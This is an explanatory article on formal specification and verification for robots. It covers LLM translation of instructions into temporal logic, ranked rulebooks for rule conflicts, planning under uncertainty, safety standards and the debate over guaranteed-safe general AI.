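Other researchers let people demonstrate what they want the robot to do. The software looks for a formula that is true of the good runs and false of any bad ones it is given. Tumova and colleagues mention work by Shah and colleagues (2018) and Chou and colleagues (2022) that learns LTL formulas this way, and several methods that learn STL formulas or the numbers in their inequalities. But many formulas fit the same examples. If a nurse demonstrates ten correct deliveries, both pharmacy formulas are true of all ten. To distinguish them, she would also have to demonstrate a run with the early visit to the ward and mark it as wrong, which she will do only if she has thought of it.

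### Translation with a chosen error rate

Language models accept instructions in any wording, but they make mistakes. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, compared several methods on 182 delivery and transport instructions:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Lang2LTL with its own examples | 53.5% |
| nl2spec, without corrections by a user | 73.2% |
| Lang2LTL with the researchers' examples added | 82.9% |
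| GPT-4o, building the formula piece by piece | 87.4% |
| CMAS, which plans directly without a formula | 88% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. Many of the mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote

F (monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument_3

instead of

F (monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument_3).

With the bracket in the wrong place, the formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the start, so no robot that starts elsewhere can satisfy it. This error shows up as soon as a planner tries to use the formula, unlike an error that makes a rule too weak.

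ConformalNL2LTL lets the user choose an acceptable error rate in advance. It builds the formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, the software asks GPT-4o the same question ten times and uses the frequency of each answer as a measure of confidence. Language models can be confident but wrong, so the software needs a threshold for how high the frequency must be.

The software sets the threshold using 200 instructions whose correct formulas are known. A second model, DeepSeek v3, answers the same questions. For each instruction, the software records the lowest frequency with which either model gave a correct piece of the formula, then sorts these numbers from highest to lowest. For an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 191st number, because 201 × 0.95 rounds up to 191. If the threshold is 0.4, the software will keep every answer that a model gives at least four times out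 of ten.

On a new instruction, one of the following then happens at each piece:

- GPT-4o has one answer above the threshold, and the software uses it.
- GPT-4o has several. The software then keeps those that DeepSeek v3 also gives often enough, and uses the answer if only one is left.
- Several answers are still left, and a person chooses.
- No correct answer is left, and the translation stops and counts as a failure.

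The guarantee follows from an argument about rank. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the 200, its lowest frequency is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined list, so the probability that it lies at or above the threshold is at least 191/201, or just over 95%. When it does, the kept answers include the correct piece at every step, and either that piece is the only answer kept or the person picks it.

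Sundarsingh and colleagues tested this on 20 new instructions at a time, repeating the whole procedure ten times. They also tried instructions of other kinds, about sending messages, talking to people and exploring, while keeping the threshold from the delivery tasks:

| Target | Delivery tasks: correct | Delivery tasks: a person had to help | Other tasks: correct | Other tasks: a person had to help |
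|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On delivery tasks, the results match the targets apart from small deviations expected with so few tests. The second model mainly saves people work, since without it a person had to help with 30% to 36.5% of the instructions. The guarantee does not apply to the other tasks. With a target of 99%, the method failed on 15.5% of them and requested help on only 6%. A hospital that calibrates the software on deliveries and then uses it for cleaning would have no bound on the error.

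The bound also depends on what counts as correct. One instruction in the data was to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 "while" delivering a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the delivery can happen at any time, or only after the robot has reached the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading and counted the second as an error. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with the person who prepared the 200 examples. A nurse who understands "while" differently may get the wrong formula more often than the chosen error rate.

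### How well people read formulas

Translation software is often meant to leave the final check to a person. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this. The 62 participants were adults from the general public and from research groups in formal methods. They looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to bring a flag home without running into stationary red players. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL specification for blue's plans, and chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some such plans lose, or no plan can satisfy it.

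The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who always answered "always wins" would have scored about 50%. Participants were biased towards that answer. They judged most valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped once they had found it. A nurse who did the same would approve the looser pharmacy formula once she saw that it allowed the delivery she had in mind.

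Presenting specifications as indented English or decision trees did not improve the scores significantly, although participants preferred the English, so the symbols were not the main obstacle. Only 13 participants knew formal methods. They did somewhat better, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Because the task was also new to everybody and a wrong answer cost only 67 cents, Siu and colleagues do not apply the score directly to people who check real robots. The score does count against the common claim that such formulas are interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but the papers' own authors.

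Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, examined where the misunderstandings arise. Two of them had attended a talk on LTL for robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither he nor the audience noticed. They first collected questions and typical errors from 90 students in a logic course, then gave the most revealing questions to three more groups. The table shows how many of the answers were wrong:

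| Group | From formula to English | From English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing a formula was about twice as error-prone as reading one. The most common writing mistake was leaving out an "always". In the hospital, "once the robot has been in the ward, it must never enter the kitchen" is G (ward ⇒ G ¬kitchen). Without the inner G, the formula only forbids the robot to be in the ward and the kitchen at the same time, which is impossible anyway. When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 forgot that "p until q" requires q to happen. They would expect ¬ward U pharmacy to be true of a robot that never leaves its dock.

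Participants had less trouble judging whether a single run satisfied a formula. This suggests showing people runs as well as formulas, which Siu and colleagues also recommend. The tool STL Debugger does this for signals. The user writes a formula, looks at example signals and revises the formula if the signals don't match what they meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that logicians used the tool to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations, and that it helped them as well as beginners.

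For the pharmacy formulas, the engineer could find the useful example by having an ordinary planner search the hospital map for a route that satisfies the looser formula and violates the stricter one. The planner would return the route on which the robot crosses the ward with an empty tray, and the nurse would only have to decide whether the robot may take it.

### When no plan satisfies every rule

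Even correctly written rules can conflict with one another or be impossible to follow in a given building. Synthesis then finds the specification unrealizable, but a robot already in a corridor still has to act.

In 2011 Georgios Fainekos proposed specification revision for motion planning. If no route satisfies the formula, the software explains why and suggests a similar formula that some route can satisfy. One way to find it is to remove as few requirements as possible from the transitions of the formula's automaton until an accepting path exists. If the ward is locked, for example, the software could suggest rounds that include only the pharmacy. The staff can then accept the new task or unlock the door.

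Minimum-violation planning, which Jana Tumova and others developed in 2013, keeps the original rules and finds the route that breaks them least. Suppose a cleaner has polished the whole width of the corridor, and the robot has to stay off polished floor. The automaton for this rule normally has no next state once the robot touches the polish. The planner adds a transition that ignores the violation but carries a penalty, which grows with the time spent on the polish and with the rule's priority. A search then finds the route with the lowest total penalty. If one route crosses the polish for four seconds and another for two, the robot takes the two-second route. With several levels of priority, the planner compares penalties at the highest level first and moves to the next level only if they are equal.

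Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) generalised this idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule. Two rules can be ranked one above the other, ranked equally, or left unranked relative to each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

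In February 2026, Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli published the journal paper *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*. In Iowa State University's account of the work, Wongpiromsarn says robots increasingly face situations "where some rules may have to be bent" and need a principled way to justify their choice.

### A broken-down van and three ranked rules

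Suppose a van has broken down in a car's lane, and its driver is changing a wheel on the side facing the traffic. The car has three rules, in this order:

1. Stay at least 1 m from people. The violation is the missing distance.
2. Do not cross the solid centre line. The violation is the time spent over it.
3. Do not delay the passengers. The violation is the delay.

Every option breaks one of them badly. The last two columns give weighted sums, with 100 points per missing metre, 1 point per second of delay, and either 10 or 12 points per second over the line:

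| Option | Missing distance | Time over the line | Delay | Sum with 10 points | Sum with 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the tow truck | 0 m | 0 s | 600 s | 600 | 600 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0.5 m | 0 s | 5 s | 55 | 55 |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 4 s | 8 s | 48 | 56 |

With a 10-point penalty for crossing the line, the car that minimises the sum crosses it. If an engineer raises the penalty to 12 points to discourage crossing, the car squeezes past the driver at half a metre instead. Raising the weight for people only makes the same problem occur at a smaller shortfall. At 1,000 points per metre, the car would no longer accept a gap half a metre too narrow, but with 10 points for the line it would still accept one 4 cm too narrow, at 45 points.

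The rulebook rules out squeezing past at the first comparison, regardless of the lower rules. It then ranks waiting above crossing because waiting does not violate the rule about the line, so the passengers sit behind the van for ten minutes. Under a strict ranking, no violation of a lower rule can outweigh a violation of a higher one, so the car would also wait for an hour to avoid one second over the line. Designers who don't want this can add a rule against delays of more than two minutes and rank it above the rule about the line. The car then crosses the line and still keeps its distance from the driver. If the designers don't rank these two rules against each other, waiting and crossing become incomparable, and the car may do either.

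Engineers often divide requirements into hard constraints, which a plan must satisfy, and soft ones, which it should. *Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts* (Oxford, 2026) reports the researchers' objection that this approach fails in a dilemma. If a pedestrian steps out and the car can only brake too late or swerve into oncoming traffic, both options violate the hard constraint and the solver finds no solution. A rulebook can still rank the two options. If the violation is measured by impact speed, the car brakes and hits the pedestrian at 10 km/h rather than swerving and hitting an oncoming car at 40 km/h. But the people in the oncoming car have seat belts and the pedestrian has no protection, so a measure of expected injury might reverse the choice. Somebody therefore has to decide how to measure violations as well as how to rank the rules.

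Oxford also reports that the new planning algorithms were efficient in tests and did better than standard methods in situations where those broke down.

### Permissions, exceptions and repairs

A ranked list does not directly express some features of laws, such as exceptions, permission from a person in charge, and the duty that breaking a rule can create to put things right. Lawyers and logicians describe these with defeasible deontic logic, which deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden ("deontic") and lets a stronger rule override a conclusion ("defeasible").

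For the hospital, an engineer using deontic logic could write that the robot must stay out of the ward, that a robot with a nurse's authorisation may enter it, and that the permission overrides the prohibition. LTL can express this as G (¬authorised ⇒ ¬ward), but each new exception requires rewriting the formula, while in deontic logic the engineer adds a rule and its priority. Deontic logic can also express what the robot must do if it breaks a rule. For example, the robot must stay out of the ward, but if it is there anyway, it must leave. In LTL, G ¬ward is false once the robot enters, and the formula doesn't specify what the robot should do next.

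In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) connected this logic to a motion planner. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid whose central cell is off limits. When a sign turns yellow, the arm has to push the cube to a checkpoint. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the arm may use the centre. Otherwise the sign turns red and the arm has to stop.

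The planner grows a tree of possible pushes. For each push, a trained network called a world model predicts the result, and small additional networks extract the cube's position and the colour of the sign from that prediction. The legal reasoner derives what is forbidden from these facts, and the planner deletes every push it expects to end in a forbidden cell. The planner then carries out one push and starts again. According to Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026), each legal verdict takes 16.6 ms on average, compared with about 12.5 seconds for planning each push.

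The robot obeyed the law in 64.7% of 400 trials and reached its goal in 66.2%. It obeyed the law 5.9 times as often as it did with the same planner without laws. Waldner and colleagues also tried a version that kept illegal pushes in the tree and added a penalty for each, as in a weighted sum. With that version, the robot reached the goal far more often than it obeyed the law. When they made the first version keep a margin around forbidden cells to allow for errors in the predicted position, compliance rose to 88.7%, and the robot also reached the goal more often.

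The robot responded to permission. Cognizant AI Lab reports that when it had the chance to enter the centre, it did so in 7.4% of decisions while entry was forbidden and in 53.5% once the sign was green. The researchers also added a law during the run that required the cube to return to its starting cell and cancelled any permission. In 152 trials the cube was in the centre when the law was added, in 112 of them with permission. Under the duty to leave, it was out by the next time step in 114 of the 152.

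Waldner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to two gaps between the law and the robot. In one, which they call the grounding gap, the reasoner is given wrong facts. For example, the world model predicts that a push will leave the cube in a permitted cell, and the reasoner correctly allows the push given that prediction, but the cube slides into the centre. RoboGuard has the same weakness when its map leaves out a person.

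The ontological gap arises after the verdict, because "the cube must not be in the centre" can be interpreted in several ways. The rule could apply to the middle of the cube or to all of it, and only at the end of each push or throughout. The cube is 9 cm wide, so if only its middle counts, almost 4.5 cm of it can stick into the forbidden cell. In the experiment, any overlap counted as a violation. Compliance differed drastically between interpretations that were all faithful to the text of the law. Somebody has to decide what the law means in centimetres, so a better camera would not close this gap.

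### Who decides

As Oxford describes the proposal by Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli, regulators or the law would set the base rules, such as not harming people or property, and manufacturers would add lower-ranked rules, such as keeping to the lane. A lower rule can then only choose among outcomes that the base rules leave tied or unranked. The base rules need thresholds to give manufacturers any freedom. If the rule about people treats every extra centimetre of distance as better, two routes will almost never tie, and the rules below it will almost never matter. With a threshold of 1 m, beyond which all distances are equally good, the manufacturer can choose among all the routes that keep that distance.

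For the hospital robot, national law might put people's safety first, the hospital might add rules about the stairwell and hygiene, and the manufacturer might rank energy use last. The hospital would also have to decide who may change the list while the robot is working, since a planner like Waldner and colleagues' accepts new laws during a task. An explicit ranking lets a court or regulator check after an accident whether the robot followed it. The same ranking may not suit every place, since Censi and colleagues list local culture, along with law and ethics, among the sources of a car's conflicting objectives.

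No regulator provides a list of rules that engineers can load directly into a car. *Behavior Taxonomies and Rulebooks for Safety-Assured Autonomous Driving* (workshop at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, 2026) described the requirements for automated driving as fragmented and hard to certify, and called rulebooks that connect regulation with algorithms an open problem. Until such rulebooks exist, the companies that build the robots will set much of the ranking themselves, including the measures and thresholds that determine when a rule counts as broken.

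## From the model to the physical robot

A car can keep 1 m away from people only if it can locate both them and itself. Most planners and proofs assume that these positions are known and that the robot moves as its equations predict. On a real robot, the sensors are noisy, wind and currents push it off course, and nobody can predict exactly what happens when it touches something. Each of these errors affects a guarantee differently.

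### Planning with an uncertain position

A robot with noisy sensors can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it may be in. The simplest kind is a bell curve, whose mean is the robot's best estimate of its position and whose standard deviation measures the uncertainty of that estimate. A program called a Kalman filter updates the belief after every movement and measurement.

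The update adds the measurement's precision to that of the position estimate, where precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the delivery robot's estimate has a standard deviation of 20 cm, a precision of 25 per square metre. A measurement with a typical error of 10 cm adds 100, so the precision rises to 125 and the standard deviation falls to about 9 cm. A measurement with a typical error of 1 m adds only 1, which leaves the standard deviation at almost 20 cm. The uncertainty grows again as the robot drives on.

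Since a bell curve never quite reaches zero, no plan can make it certain that the robot stays off the stairs. The rule therefore has to limit the probability of a violation. For a straight edge, a limit of 1% means

estimated distance − 2.33 · standard deviation ≥ 0.

If the robot estimates that it is 40 cm from the top step, with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the left side is about −6.5 cm and the robot breaks the rule. After the good measurement the left side is about +19 cm, although the robot hasn't moved. Planners can use the value of the left side as the rule's robustness. A rule can also refer to the uncertainty directly. *Control in Belief Space with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Vasile, Leahy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of going to a region and reducing the variance of the position estimate below 0.1 m².

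Tumova and colleagues describe two tasks from a 2023 study by Vahs, Pek and Tumova. In both, the robot moves through a "light-dark" world, where its sensors are accurate in bright areas and poor in dark ones. In the first task, it must reach two goals and avoid two obstacles. In the second, it must stay in its starting area until its uncertainty is low, move slowly while its uncertainty is high, and eventually reach a goal. The robot seeks out bright areas even though the formulas don't include light, because a more precise estimate makes the rules easier to satisfy.

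The 2023 planner used a gradient-based solver, which can stop at a poor plan or miss a feasible one. In *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming*, Han, Verhagen and colleagues (2026) remove this weakness for robots with linear motion and sensors whose precision varies suitably with position. They describe the robot's belief by its precision, which makes the risk rules convex. They also allow the planner to use a lower precision than the filter would deliver, but never a higher one. Knowing less cannot help the robot satisfy any of their rules, so every plan that works with the lower precision also works with the true one.

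They adapted both tasks and compared their planner with a gradient-based one that had eight starting guesses:

| Task | New planner: robustness | New planner: time | Gradient-based: robustness | Gradient-based: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles, reach one of two goals | 0.146 | 83.0 s | 0.129 | 170.1 s |
| Move cautiously until certain | 0.0047 | 5.6 s | −0.057 | 204.1 s |

In the first task, the gap between the obstacles was too narrow for the robot's initial uncertainty, so the robot detoured to a light before driving through. It then chose a smaller, better-lit goal over the nearer one. In the second task, the gradient-based solver found no valid plan. The new planner found its first valid plan for each task in about two seconds and spent the remaining time improving it and proving it was the best.

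These results come from simulations, and the proof concerns an idealised belief. Han and colleagues assume that every future measurement will match its prediction, so the estimated position never jumps. They also calculate each measurement's quality from the estimated position. If that position is lit but the robot is really half a metre outside the light, its measurements will be less precise than planned.

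### The risk of a step and the risk of a mission

As with probabilistic shields, a limit on the risk of each step does not limit the risk of the whole drive. If the limit is 1%, the errors at 100 steps are independent and the robot is at the limit each time, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep the mission's risk at 1%, the robot may take a risk of only about 0.01% at each step. If its estimated distance from the edge has a standard deviation of 10 cm, that estimate has to be at least 37 cm instead of 23 cm. In a narrow corridor, the extra 14 cm may mean that no plan exists.

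Position errors are usually not independent. If the robot's estimate is 30 cm off now, it will probably be about as far off a tenth of a second later. If the same error lasted for the whole drive and the robot followed a straight edge at a constant distance, the mission's risk would stay at 1%. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are related can add up the risks of all the steps, because the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the sum. A limit of 0.01% at each of 100 steps therefore always keeps the mission's risk at or below 1%, though it may be much stricter than necessary.

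The shape of a region matters in the same way. Han and colleagues define "inside the room" with a separate risk rule for each wall. In a rectangular room with a 1% limit per wall, the probability that the robot is outside at a single step can be almost 4%.

### How strong a current the rule survives

Engineers can measure a sensor's noise in a laboratory, but they may have no measurements of the currents where an underwater vehicle has to work. Verhagen, Lindemann and Tumova (2024), in *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets*, therefore look for the strongest current under which a controller can still satisfy the rule, and compute that controller at the same time. An operator can then compare this limit with the conditions at sea before launching the vehicle.

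The vehicle moves in a plane, and the model describes it by two coordinates, a speed and a heading. A current pushes ten times as hard on its side as on its front, so a current of 0.3 m/s carries it along at 0.3 m/s if it is broadside, but at only 0.03 m/s if it faces the current. In the first example, the vehicle has to stay in a region next to a rock from second 7 to second 8. The plan with the best ordinary robustness gets it there early and keeps it well inside the region. The plan that tolerates the strongest current instead turns the vehicle to face the current, and works for currents of up to 1 m/s.

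The computation uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with the current as the disturbance. The software starts with a limit on the current that is certainly too high and works backwards from the end of the task. For each region the vehicle has to visit, the software computes the states from which the vehicle can get there on time whatever the current does within the limit. If these states don't cover the whole preceding region, the software lowers the limit by 0.05 m/s and tries again.

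In the main example, an inspection, the vehicle can either visit region A and later hold position in region D, or hold position in C and later visit B. The first option tolerates currents of up to 0.3 m/s and the second only 0.15 m/s, so the software chooses the first. The hardest part is staying in D for half a second, because the vehicle can't push back against a sideways current. Depending on when the vehicle visits A, this part tolerates between 0.05 and 0.3 m/s. The last leg, from D to the finish, would tolerate 0.5 m/s. The whole computation took 93 seconds.

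Verhagen and colleagues prove that the controller satisfies the rule for every current up to the computed limit. The true limit may be higher, since their method requires the controller to succeed from every point in each region, including points the vehicle would never pass through. The vehicle exists only in simulation, and the method scales poorly, as other grid-based methods do.

Any flaw in the equations also affects the proof. As printed, they add the current's effects on the front and the side of the vehicle, which can have opposite signs. At a heading about 6° away from facing the current, the two effects cancel and the modelled current doesn't move the vehicle, though a real vehicle would still drift. Because the software looks for the best possible controller in the model, it could choose one that steers towards such a heading.

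### Moving objects by bumping into them

Contact is especially hard to model, because a small difference in how two bodies meet can change where they go next. Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Collaborative Object Transportation in Space via Impact Interactions*, study robots that move an object in weightlessness by bumping into it. Between impacts, the object drifts in a straight line at constant speed. They use an STL rule to specify where the object must be and when, and a mixed-integer program to choose the time, place and velocity of every impact.

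To keep the equations linear, the planner treats the robots and the object as points that don't rotate. If a robot of mass m_R and speed v_R hits an object of mass m_O and speed v_O, the object's new speed is

[(1 + e) m_R v_R + (m_O − e m_R) v_O] / (m_R + m_O).

The number e, between 0 and 1, measures how elastic the impact is. Suppose the robot, moving at 10 cm/s, hits a stationary object of equal mass. With e = 1, the object leaves at 10 cm/s and drifts 4.5 m in 45 seconds. With e = 0.8, it leaves at 9 cm/s and is 45 cm short of that point when the next robot is due to catch it.

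Verhagen and Tumova therefore offer a second planner, which maximises the velocity error that the plan can tolerate after each impact. For transport along a corridor, its plan tolerates errors of up to 1.9 cm/s in each direction. A throw and a catch would be enough if there were no errors, but the plan includes a third impact so that a robot can correct the object's course. For a route around an obstacle, the plan tolerates only 0.55 cm/s, so the 1 cm/s error in the example would be too large.

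Even the second planner ignores the size of the bodies. Suppose the robot and the object are discs with a radius of 20 cm, and the robot's path passes 10 cm to one side of the object's centre. If the contact is smooth, the object leaves at an angle of about 14° and is 1 m off course after 4 m. A second program therefore replans while the object is drifting towards the robot. It uses the object's measured position and velocity and the shapes of both bodies to calculate how the robot has to hit the object to send it to the next planned impact. In one simulation, the robot first had to back away from the object to make room to reach the right speed.

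Replanning makes the transport work, but Verhagen and Tumova state that the robots are no longer guaranteed to satisfy the STL rule. The online program aims for the next planned impact and doesn't include the rule. As with the walking robot Cassie, the evidence for the complete system is experimental. They tested it with two robots and one object that floated on air above a flat floor. Slight unevenness in the floor would have changed the object's path, so the object ran its own controller to keep its velocity constant. The experiment therefore tests the impacts and the replanning, but not the assumption that an object without motors drifts in a straight line.

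### A fault that 300 miles of driving did not reveal

In 2007, Alice, the California Institute of Technology's self-driving Ford, took part in the qualifying event for the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles organised by the US military's research agency. Alice had to turn left while merging into traffic, but its planner, emergency braking and steering limit together trapped it in the middle of the intersection, and it almost caused a collision.

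Alice had driven more than 300 miles in tests before the fault first appeared, as Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) report. That distance is limited evidence of reliability, because a vehicle that fails once every 100 miles on average still has a 5% chance of completing 300 miles without a failure. This calculation also assumes that the test roads are as difficult as the competition course. If sharp left turns beside a barrier are rare in the tests, the tests provide little evidence of how the vehicle will handle them.

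Formal analysis came afterwards. *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Vehicle System* reports that model checking all of Alice was infeasible because there were too many states. The researchers split the vehicle's requirements into requirements for its components, which they could check separately, and verified that different software modules kept consistent records of the vehicle's state. This result doesn't cover the fault in the intersection, which involved motion as well as software. To address that fault, members of the team analysed the planner and the steering controller together and derived geometric conditions on the planner's paths under which the controller can follow them safely. If the steering model is right, a planner that meets these conditions can't produce the kind of turn that stopped Alice.

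Formal methods have since become common in robotics research. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) examined 156 papers from a search covering 2007 to 2018 and found 63 within its scope. The case studies included home assistants, surgical robots, pilotless aircraft and football-playing robots. These papers show what researchers have tried, but it is harder to tell how many robots in service depend on formal methods. The survey also leaves out detailed models of human behaviour, which Luckcuck and colleagues considered beyond what formal methods could do at the time.

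By 2025 and 2026, barrier filters were running on four-legged robots and humanoids, and researchers were attaching monitors to Autoware's driving software. Most of the evidence still comes from laboratories and short trials. In their 2026 overview, Tumova and colleagues conclude that uncertainty, inaccurate models and computing time continue to limit the use of formal synthesis in real systems.

### What standards and regulators require

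Luckcuck and colleagues argue that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. The main rules for robots require manufacturers to assess the risks, reduce them and document that the protective measures work, but they do not require a formal proof.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025, which replaced that of 2011. It requires safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, to reach a specified level of reliability. For robots that share a space with people, it includes a calculation much like the stopping rules in the dL proofs. The required distance is the sum of

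- how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes,
- how far the robot moves before it starts braking,
- its braking distance, and
- allowances for late detection and measurement errors.

The usual assumption is that people walk at 1.6 m/s. For a robot that drives at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 2 m/s², the first three parts come to 0.96 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.31 m. The corresponding dL rule gave 1.38 m, for a slightly slower person and a robot that may still accelerate before it brakes. A proof can support such a calculation, but the manufacturer still has to show that the real brakes and sensors perform as assumed. The standard covers only industrial robots, so the hospital's delivery robot needs a different one.

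In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy to stay within their defined task and movement space. In temporal logic, the limit on movement space is an "always" rule. A manufacturer may include a proof that the rule holds in the technical documentation, but the proof doesn't by itself establish that the machine complies.

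The regulation also requires an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. This could give manufacturers a legal reason to use shields. If a fixed shield performs the safety function and the learned controller does not, the manufacturer can argue that this requirement doesn't apply. The outcome will depend on how assessors distinguish the shield's role from the controller's.

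Aviation goes further in accepting formal evidence. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the standard for airborne software, lets manufacturers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They must show that the method is sound, justify every assumption, and still run tests on the actual computer. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, covers runtime assurance, which applies the Simplex principle to aircraft functions that nobody can fully verify. The evidence then must cover the monitor, the switch and the trusted recovery function.

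The US Air Force has used this principle in its F-16 fighters since 2014. A system predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and takes control from the pilot at the last moment. Here the pilot is the unverified controller, and the recovery is a simple manoeuvre that engineers can test thoroughly. A robot carrying a patient has no such obvious recovery, since stopping or letting go may cause harm.

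### The dispute over general-purpose AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending guarantees of this kind to general-purpose AI. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

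A robot's guarantee has the same parts, but its model covers only one machine and a few facts about a building. A general-purpose system can write software, advise a doctor or persuade a voter, so its model would have to cover computers, bodies and people. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that no adequate model of this kind exists or is likely to exist soon. For example, a proof about a crude model of the human body doesn't show that a new substance is harmless. Even with a perfect model, someone would still have to measure the current state of the world accurately enough to apply it.

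Supporters of the proposal reply that the model doesn't have to be complete. It can allow for more outcomes than are possible, as a conservative abstraction does for a robot, and it can represent its own uncertainty. People can also limit the AI to a bounded task, such as running a power grid, and have a verified gate check each output. AI systems may help write the models, while people and proof checkers examine the results.

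The experience with robots supports this reply for bounded tasks. Verhagen and colleagues could prove something useful without knowing the current, because they could calculate how much current the vehicle would tolerate. But they knew that the uncertainty came from a current and how it entered the equations. A wider margin for the current would not have protected the vehicle from a fishing net. Nobody has yet listed the quantities that could go wrong for an AI system that talks to millions of people, and without that list nobody can set the margins of a cautious model.
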